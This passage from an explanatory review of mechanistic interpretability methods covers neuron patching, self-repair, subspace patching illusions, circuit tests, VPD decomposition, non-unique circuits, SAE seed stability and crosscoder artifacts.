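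Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions. The margin changed by no more than about 1%, whether or not the other question had the same correct option. Replacing them with their averages also made no difference. The activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53, so zeroing the neurons had removed a nearly constant signal.

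The neurons could still carry information about the subject or format, such as that the prompt is about capitals or offers two options, because every replacement value came from a question that shared both. But the experiment shows that a group of neurons can have a larger effect than random neurons, with effects that add up and transfer to new questions, without carrying anything specific to a question. The transfer should have raised suspicion, because neurons that represented Paris would have little reason to matter equally for questions about other cities.

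### All subsets of 12 neurons

The second study used questions that combine two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then name Scar as the killer of Simba's father. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, here Simba, the bridge. The study started with 20 such questions and kept those each model answered well enough, which left 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B.

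For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied their activations from a run on the first half of the question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the whole question. The patch affected only the last token of the prompt. Yavuz counted it as successful if the model then preferred the bridge to the correct answer, and tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in the same way.

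| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer changed by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answer changed by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest sufficient subset, for each question that changed | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Questions with two sufficient subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

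The full group was therefore never necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. On 17 of the 28 questions that changed, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer alone. A researcher who found only one of them might have reported it as the place where the model stores the bridge.

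These separate subsets were more common when the model's initial margin was small. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. A small margin is easy to overturn, so many different subsets can do it. When the margin is small, their existence is therefore as much evidence of how close the model was to the wrong answer as of how it stores information. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls this analysis exploratory.

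The effects were less additive than in the first study. A sum of single-neuron effects still fitted well (R² between 0.84 and 0.90), but subsets typically had about 80% of the predicted effect. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs across the three models interacted by more than the threshold. However, low numerical precision made the measurements noisy, so the threshold could be 1.5 logits or more. Many smaller interactions could have gone uncounted and could account for the shortfall.

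Unlike the neurons in the first study, these mainly affected their own question. The same 12 neurons changed the margin by more than 150% on that question, but by only 9% to 18% on others. Patching also raised the logit of the bridge by a median of 4.1, so it didn't merely damage the correct answer. But activations copied from an unrelated two-fact question still removed 85% to 92% of the margin, roughly half the effect of the matching patch. Yavuz therefore does not claim that the neurons represent only the bridge.

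The evidence is best read as a pilot. Yavuz ran the study alone on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, using at most 11 questions per model and one random group per question. Yavuz also revised several definitions during the study and lists the changes. The selection favoured neurons that matter individually, so it could miss ones that matter only in combination. Subsets of neurons outside the chosen 12 might also work, so the smallest sufficient subset in the table may not be the smallest in the model.

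### Compensation by later layers

Removing a component can change what other components do. In the circuit for choosing between two names, Wang and colleagues found backup heads, which contribute little until a researcher ablates the main name movers, and then replace much of their effect. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated a layer of a language model, later layers often compensated for part of the lost effect. They named this the Hydra effect, though researchers now usually call it self-repair.

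Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. Suppose head A normally adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and head B adds 4 only when A is missing. Ablating A lowers the score by only 1, ablating B has no effect, and ablating both lowers the score by 5. The interaction, 5 − 1 − 0 = 4, reveals the backup, but researchers can calculate it only if they think to ablate both heads together.

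Rushing and Nanda (2024) later found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied greatly between inputs. Some of what looks like a backup mechanism is a side effect of a normalisation step near the end of the network, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If an ablation shortens the residual stream vector, this step enlarges everything that remains.

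An ablation with no effect therefore has at least two explanations: the network doesn't use the component, or something else compensates. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, could rule out much of the second explanation. Their network estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light that a detector records in Antarctic ice. Its final part, the direction head, calculates the direction from a single vector. The researchers trained an SAE on that vector, found latents for properties such as an event's brightness, and checked those latents on new data and in independently trained SAEs.

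Removing or overwriting these latents, individually or in groups, left the predicted direction almost unchanged. The direction head has no other input, so the information couldn't have reached it by another route. The test could detect an effect, since replacing the whole vector with its mean changed the direction by an average of 56 degrees. The researchers then trained a second head to predict the size of the error from the same vector, and its output did depend on several of the latents. Even within one network, then, whether a component is necessary depends on which output the researcher measures.

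### Patching that opens an unused pathway

Compensation can hide a real contribution, and patching can create an effect that doesn't reflect normal processing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated the second problem for subspace patching, which replaces an activation's value along one direction and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged.

The argument works with an activation of just two numbers, (x, y). The number x is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, but no later part of the network uses it. Later parts do use y, which is always 0 on these inputs. The activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and neither x nor y explains any difference in the output.

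Now the researcher patches the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, copying its value from the first kind of input into a run on the second. The value changes from −1/√2 to 1/√2, a difference of √2, so the new activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output changes because y is now 1. The patch has let information in x activate a pathway through y that was inactive on both inputs. Patching x alone gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the output, and patching y alone replaces 0 with 0.

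Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same pattern in the name task and in factual recall, and called it an interpretability illusion. They recommended separating the part of a direction that can affect later layers from the part that can't, and checking whether the first part works alone. They also described a case in the name task where subspace patching succeeded because earlier work on the circuit had shown where to look, so they were not arguing against the method altogether.

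Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition was too broad. They showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under it, and argued that the cases found in real models resulted from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions. Neither side disputes the arithmetic above, but they disagree about how often it describes real experiments and whether a direction that fails the check must be wrong.

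Later work extended the concern from single directions to more flexible maps. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues and the false variables in *Parasite Features* are further reasons to test each part of a patched direction separately.

### Formal tests of circuits

Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They set three conditions for an ideal circuit:

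- By itself, the circuit should perform the task as well as the full model, so that each does better than the other about equally often.
- Once researchers remove the circuit, the output of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full model's output.
- Every connection should matter. Removing one should change performance more than removing a connection that the researchers had added to the circuit at random.

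A more lenient test is whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits of the same size. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. The two circuits built into networks met the ideal conditions, while the four discovered in trained transformers, including the one for the name task, met them to varying degrees.

These tests made it harder to accept a circuit on the basis of one favourable score. But the first test assumes that the circuit and model perform equally well unless the data show otherwise, so a poor circuit can pass if there are too few inputs to reveal the difference. The tests also provide little evidence about partial removals. A circuit may work when everything outside it is removed but fail when some of those parts are restored.

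### Removing the worst combination

VPD, the adversarial parameter decomposition method of Bushnaq and colleagues, addresses this last problem. (The V is from "adversarial", since APD was already in use.) Like the earlier SPD, it gives each piece of a weight matrix an importance g on each token, and the output should stay the same when each piece is multiplied by any number between its g and 1.

SPD tests this with random shares. If damage occurs only when each of 20 pieces is in one particular half of its range, about one random draw in a million will reveal it. VPD therefore also searches for the most damaging combination. Each training step works roughly like this:

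1. VPD writes every weight matrix as a sum of pieces plus a remainder, which makes the total exact. It counts the remainder as unimportant on every token and penalises its size.
2. The original model processes a batch of text. A second transformer reads the model's activations and predicts g for every piece at every token.
3. An optimiser adjusts the shares three times, starting from where it stopped in the previous training step. Each adjustment makes the output differ more from the original, but no share may fall below g.
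4. Training then changes the pieces and the second transformer to reduce this difference, while also pushing the g values down.

With the settings that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the full loss is

L = 0.5L_worst + 0.5L_random + 0.0002L_importance + 0.0001L_frequency + 10⁷L_remainder

L_worst and L_random measure the difference in output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. L_importance sums the g values after raising them to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A g of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to L_importance at the start but about 0.4 at the end, so late training removes pieces that matter only slightly.

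L_frequency discourages a piece from doing two unrelated jobs. If g is always 0 or 1, a piece that matters on s tokens in the batch adds a penalty proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). On this scale, one piece that matters on 100 tokens adds 666, while two pieces that each matter on 50 tokens add a total of 567. Splitting the jobs between two pieces therefore lowers the penalty, even though the token counts still sum to 100.

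Bushnaq and colleagues trained the decomposition of their four-layer model on about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what they had used to train the model itself. They then measured how well the pieces predict text. The loss in this table is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, and the last column gives the share of the original training needed to reach the same loss.

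| What remains in the network | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The sum of the pieces leaves very little unexplained. Its loss differs from the original model's by only 0.01, which corresponds to an apparent loss of 18% of training because models improve slowly late in training. Using only the pieces selected as important leaves more unexplained. The loss is then 2.94, which means that the correct token typically gets a probability about a fifth lower than in the original model. The pieces therefore add up to the right weights, but the account of which pieces matter on each token is incomplete.

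### The princess and the bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for the pieces behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that predicts "her", first with everything else removed and then with random and worst-case removals. The first search found six pieces, and the second, stricter search found 150.

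| Treatment of the other pieces | Probability of "her", 6 pieces | Probability of "her", 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Weakened at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Weakened in the most damaging way found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces in the small set are enough to predict "her", but they don't account for how probable the full model makes it relative to the alternatives. Four of them carry information from "princess" to the next position through the last attention layer, and the other two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". However, they give the word a higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that removing the other pieces also removed competing predictions.

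The bracket example gives better evidence for the stricter search because it includes a check against the intact model. Removing the important outputs of the second attention layer at the relevant position lowered the bracket's probability in the intact model from 0.547 to 0.015. Within the circuit from the strict search, the same removal left a probability of 0.021 under worst-case conditions. When the researchers removed everything outside the circuit instead, the probability stayed close to 1. From that result, they would have wrongly concluded that this attention layer did not matter.

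### How much robustness is enough?

The "worst" combination is only the worst one the search can reach. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Removing pieces that VPD marks as unimportant can therefore still ruin the output if a long enough search is used to select them.

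There are good reasons to want a decomposition to be somewhat robust, so that it still works when some unimportant components are left in. Goodfire gives the example of an absurd decomposition with a separate component for every input. Each component reproduces the right output for its own input and counts as unimportant for every other input. This decomposition is only a lookup table, yet it fits perfectly when all the unimportant components are removed and fails only when some are left in. If a decomposition is robust, the components needed for one input can be combined with those needed for another without spoiling either output, so explanations of single predictions can be combined into an explanation of the model.

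Complete robustness may be too much to ask, however. If half of 10,000 unneeded pieces each raise a logit by 0.001 and the other half each lower it by 0.001, weakening them at random typically changes the logit by about 0.03, but removing only those that raise it lowers it by 5. A strict test would count thousands of pieces as important because of tiny effects that normally cancel. Goodfire accepts that leaving such pieces out makes a description only mostly faithful, and suggests requiring enough robustness for the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. This is reasonable, but it sets no fixed standard that a decomposition could fail.

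Editing the model is a more practical test. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one piece writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, and Goodfire's *Paper Summary* concludes that VPD has identified real computational machinery. The comparison in the full paper supports a weaker conclusion. A conventional fine-tuning method, which uses no decomposition, produced the same change with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects near emoticons but not across text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked and the investigation as very preliminary.

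The comparison between VPD and transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers, also gave mixed results. VPD predicted text better for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. VPD had no clear lead when the methods shared objectives, though it performed better than transcoders on objectives it had not been trained on.

It is uncertain whether VPD works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* tested it on one weight matrix in each of three pretrained models. A language model was shown four passages on which one component was active and a fifth on which a different component was active, and was asked to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small but only 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, while the paper's own method scored between 0.57 and 0.68. Removing VPD's components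 also changed a chosen feature no more precisely than removing random components did.

This is a serious negative result, but it comes from researchers proposing an alternative. VPD is also sensitive to settings that Bushnaq and colleagues say need extensive tuning for each new model. The alternative method also learns from the output of the matrix it divides, and it drops the requirement that unimportant components stay unimportant in every combination. Its components are easier to interpret and edit, but these scores do not show whether they would pass the removal tests that the six-piece explanation of "her" failed.

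## Repeating the search for components with other data and settings

A set of components can pass every removal test even though many other sets would also have passed. In Yavuz's experiments, either of two groups of neurons that shared no neurons could often change the same answer. A researcher who searches only once can't tell how many other sets were possible. Repeating the search can reveal some of them. The researcher can change the random seed, which fixes chance choices such as the starting weights, or use new inputs, a larger dictionary or a different sparsity penalty.

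If a repeated search finds the same components, the result does not depend on the data or settings the researcher changed. It could still be wrong, because a method with a built-in error will repeat it. If the search finds different components, they may still perform the same function. Researchers can check this by testing the components from one search on the inputs used for another. The network is likely to have separate mechanisms only if the components fail on those inputs.

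### Every explanation of a very small network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of sampling a few. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks that compute logic functions such as XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they ran each possible circuit by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

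They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A reading divides each neuron's activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1, and the resulting gates must agree with the network at every step. More than one reading can satisfy this requirement. Here is an invented circuit for XOR with inputs a and b:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 0.5), output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

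| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If h₁ counts as 1 at any activation above zero and h₂ counts as 1 only at 1.5, then h₁ computes OR, h₂ computes AND, and the output is "h₁ but not h₂". If instead h₁ counts as 1 only at 2 and h₂ counts as 1 at any activation above zero, then h₁ computes AND, h₂ computes OR, and the output is "h₂ but not h₁". Both readings give the right answer for every input. The 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found had an average of 536 readings each.

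Interventions can rule out some readings. Suppose we copy h₂ from a run on 0 and 1 into a run on 1 and 1. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, which is closer to 1 than to 0. This favours the reading with h₁ as OR, which predicts 1, over the other reading, which predicts 0.

Méloux and colleagues used swaps of this kind to search in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that matched its intermediate steps. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places with a perfect match, not counting matches that were only narrower versions of others. Each algorithm had at least one perfect match. Even the stricter test therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or where.

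Méloux and colleagues found more explanations for larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

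The number of circuits somewhat exaggerates the problem, because two circuits that differ by only one connection count as different. The perfect matches with two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because the algorithms have different intermediate steps.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues think the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation, and they want researchers to state that purpose. Someone who only needs to predict or control a network can use any explanation that allows this. They see the dispute over interpretability illusions as an example. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations still allowed prediction and control, even if they might misrepresent the mechanism.

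Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest that researchers who want a single explanation require it to cover all the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Researchers could also trust an explanation only after it has passed several different kinds of test.

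They also consider that there may be no way to reach a unique explanation. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. This analogy does not fully fit the two readings of h₁ and h₂, which predict different results for the same swap. When rival explanations differ in this way, an experiment can still rule out some of them.

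### Circuits for rare and common words

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat an automated search and compare the results. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to find out whether models use different circuits to process rare and common words.

Makou and colleagues used a copying task with meaningless sequences of words. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then the first five words again, and should continue with the target. In four of the five conditions, all 16 words in a sequence came from one group of words with similar frequency in the models' training text. The four groups were matched for word length. The fifth condition, a control, drew words from all four groups in proportion to their frequency. Makou and colleagues searched for a circuit three times per condition, with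 new words each time, in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

The search method, ACDC, starts with all the connections between attention heads and MLPs and tries removing them one by one. To remove a connection, it replaces the signal sent along it with the signal from a corrupted input, which has random words in place of the five repeated words. If this changes the output by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves the connection out.

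The circuits passed the usual checks. Each did better than 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing a circuit's connections reduced the model's accuracy almost to zero. In every model except the smallest, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

The circuits also seemed to specialise. Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 55 of them shared, have an overlap of 55 / 145 = 0.38. In every model, circuits from the same frequency group overlapped slightly more than circuits from different groups, a statistically reliable difference. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer groups scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from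 the two more common groups scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. A researcher might reasonably have concluded that rare words require extra components.

To test this, Makou and colleagues took the strict core, which contains only the connections found in all five conditions, and added the connections found in just one condition. If the added connections were specialised, they should mainly have improved accuracy in the condition they came from.

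| | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a group | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.446 | 0.478 | 0.385 |
| Overlap between groups | 0.763 | 0.557 | 0.430 | 0.465 | 0.366 |
| Gain in accuracy, own condition | 0.122 | 0.304 | 0.450 | 0.513 | 0.756 |
| Gain in accuracy, other conditions | 0.099 | 0.282 | 0.434 | 0.485 | 0.733 |
| Strict core's accuracy as a share of the full circuit's | 71% | 67% | 53% | 45% | 14% |

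The added connections helped the other conditions nearly as much as their own. In the largest model, the gain on the other conditions was 97% of the gain on their own (0.733 compared with 0.756). Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most three percentage points in any model. Only about 1% of the supposedly specialised connections appeared in all three searches for their condition.

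Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, meaning that circuits differ in structure without reliable evidence that they compute anything different. They think it arises because the network has several routes for the same information. Suppose the network needs only one of two connections, A or B, and the search keeps A in three conditions and B in the other two. A and B then look like parts of different circuits, although either would work in every condition.

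This would also explain why the strict core performs so badly in large models. It excludes both A and B, because neither appears in all five conditions. A looser core, made of connections found in at least three conditions, includes A. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the looser core recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core had lost.

Repeated searches within one condition showed the same pattern. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches, yet the circuit found in each search worked about equally well on the words used in the others.

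### How much specialisation could the tests have missed?

The own-condition advantage was small, at 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, but significant in all five models. The smallest advantage the test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so the test could easily have missed a smaller one.

Makou and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to the way they removed connections, since it vanished when they replaced signals with zeros and was no longer significant when they replaced them with averages. This argument is weak. With zeros, the three largest models performed so badly that there was almost nothing to compare. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, between 4.8 and 6.9 points, although the estimates were too noisy to be significant. The evidence strongly supports a large shared mechanism but does not rule out some specialisation.

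They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a run on words of one frequency into a run on words of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two runs used words from the same frequency group. However, this result comes from the layer where copying worked best, which was near the end of most of the models. By then, the state may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms that produce answers in the same format would also pass this test.

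A negative result is more convincing if the same procedure can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads from the later layers damaged only copying, while removing the MLPs from those layers damaged only the memorised rule. The researchers had thus confirmed that these six models had two mechanisms before they searched for any circuits.

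The procedure found the difference in all six cases. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and accuracy fell to 58% when the researchers tested a circuit on the other rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This control shows that the procedure does not call every pair of circuits equivalent. The case is easy, though, because one rule relied on attention heads and the other on MLPs. Two copying mechanisms that both used attention would be harder to tell apart, and Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not guarantee the procedure can distinguish competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model.

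They repeated the main tests on a grammar task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with the subject rather than a nearer noun of the opposite number. Connections specific to one frequency group again helped the others almost as much, with ratios between 94% and 99%. But circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, transfer was better from common words to rare ones, so the earlier asymmetry does not seem to be a general effect of word frequency.

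The experiments can't show whether specialisation exists at a finer level. Each circuit either keeps a connection at every position in the text or removes it everywhere, so the tests would miss two groups using the same connection at different positions. They would also miss two groups using different features within the same attention head or MLP.

### How a looser test raises a circuit's score

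Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, which Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. If a circuit includes one of an attention head's 50 outgoing connections, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 49.

In the largest model, the strict core had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. A researcher who used only the looser, source-level test would have thought the strict core nearly complete, and would have missed that the network needed further connections and that any of several sets of them would suffice.

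Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, keeping the connections that most of them find, and testing each circuit on the data from every condition. This takes a lot of computing time. Their 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 hours on graphics processors.

### Training a sparse autoencoder with a new seed

Repeating the search is also a natural test for SAEs, because their training starts from random weights. The latents have no fixed order, so researchers first have to match each latent in one SAE to a counterpart in a second SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with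 a similarity of at least 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random seeds, but they shared only 42% of their latents. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained with different seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

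Shared latents tended to have better descriptions, but some unshared ones were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other SAE activated on one or a few characters inside longer words. A latent with a clear description therefore may not reappear in another run, and a single SAE probably misses some interpretable latents that another would find.

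Earlier work had found much greater stability. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths. In their tests, SAEs trained with that penalty also agreed more often across seeds than TopK SAEs. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents, and rose with longer training. The share of latents that reappear with a new seed therefore depends on the training settings as well as the language model.

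In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked how much the missing latents matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent's direction reappeared in the other SAEs with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but most latents reappeared in nearly all or almost none.

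The unstable latents contributed little individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable or unstable latents from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and next-token prediction much more, even though the unstable sample was four times as large. Unstable latents were active on only about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but the larger sample more than made up for this difference. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments much more often.

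However, latents can be unstable without being noise, because different runs may divide the same region of activation space along different directions. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no latent counts as found again. Both sets still span the same three-dimensional space, so this is the rotation problem confined to a small part of the network's activations.

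Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. The unstable directions from one run, taken together, lay largely in the same lower-dimensional space as those from another. A researcher could therefore reasonably claim that the network uses this space, but would have little basis for treating any one unstable latent in it as a separate component.

They also built new SAEs from the latents that appeared most often across many runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones, so choosing stable latents doesn't necessarily make reconstruction worse.

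### Changing the size of the dictionary

An SAE with a larger dictionary could describe the same information as a smaller one in more detail, or find information that the smaller one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a technique called stitching, which distinguishes these cases by adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE probably represented that information already, so the reconstruction now includes it twice.

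They applied stitching to SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents. When they doubled the dictionary from 768 to 1,536, 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one, and adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction. One of these latents was active on the phrase "make sure". On text containing this phrase, the smaller SAE's error rose 0.59 above its usual level, twice the rise in the larger SAE.

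Other latents in larger SAEs overlapped with latents from smaller ones. Some were narrower versions of a single earlier latent, but others resembled several, like the merged "red triangle" latent. Larger dictionaries can therefore merge properties as well as split them.

To look for more merged latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 directions and used about four of them to represent each latent. It represented a latent for Albert Einstein as a combination of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with E, among others. Given such a combination, a language model picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

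Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often not basic units, and that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of such units. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong, because adding latents to them directly reduced their error. The meta-SAE is less decisive evidence that latents in large SAEs are often not basic, because it explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. Much of what distinguishes the Einstein latent may therefore lie outside the combination of meta-latents. The network could also place "Einstein" near "scientist" because the two are related, without building one from the other.

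They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task, which does not determine how many components the network has.

### When a penalty makes old features look new

The choice of sparsity penalty can change a conclusion about what a model learned. Companies usually make a chat model by further training, or fine-tuning, a base model, which predicts ordinary text. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that compares the models before and after fine-tuning. It learns one dictionary for both models. Each latent j has a single strength fⱼ on a given input but two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's activations and one for the chat model's.

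If a latent's base direction has zero length, the crosscoder does not use it to reconstruct the base model. Earlier researchers had classified such latents as chat-only and suggested that fine-tuning had created them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the usual penalty can produce a zero length even when the base model has the feature. For each latent, the penalty is

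fⱼ × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

Suppose a feature has size 0.4 in the base model and 3 in the chat model, and fⱼ is 1 whenever the feature is present. If the base direction has length u, the chat direction has length v and the penalty has a weight of 1, training minimises

(0.4 − u)² + (3 − v)² + u + v

The best value of v is 2.5. The best value of u is 0, because any increase above zero raises the penalty by more than it lowers the reconstruction error. The latent therefore looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of the same feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

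A different error, latent decoupling, can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The crosscoder could instead use two latents, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction. Their penalties also add up to 2, so using the shared latent doesn't lower the penalty, and the feature may look like two features, one that fine-tuning removed and one that it created. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

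Their check, Latent Scaling, takes a supposedly chat-only latent and calculates the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations. It does the same for the chat model and divides the first multiple by the second. The result should be near 0 if the feature is new and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the multiples are 0.4 / 2.5 = 0.16 and 3 / 2.5 = 1.2, so the ratio is about 0.13, which shows that the base model has a weak version of the feature despite the zero length.

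The same calculation can show whether shrinkage or decoupling is the cause. Shrinkage leaves traces of the feature in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, while decoupling leaves them in the part it did reconstruct, because other latents have supplied them.

Minder and colleagues tested crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. They classified 3,176 latents as chat-only in a crosscoder trained with the usual penalty, but most of these showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling. They then trained another crosscoder with the BatchTopK rule, which doesn't penalise the lengths of the directions, so weak base directions no longer shrink to zero. Two separate latents also use up twice as much of the limit on active latents as one shared latent. The new crosscoder appeared to have far fewer chat-only latents, but more of them were genuine. They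 included latents for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

BatchTopK counteracts these two errors, but it can fail in other ways, as it did on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. Minder and colleagues therefore also needed evidence from the models' behaviour, so they measured how far the latents could reduce the difference between the two models' predictions. The lengths of the directions correctly identified the latents that reduced it most in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the crosscoder with the usual penalty, where only Latent Scaling could identify them.

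## Dissociation experiments in people and language models

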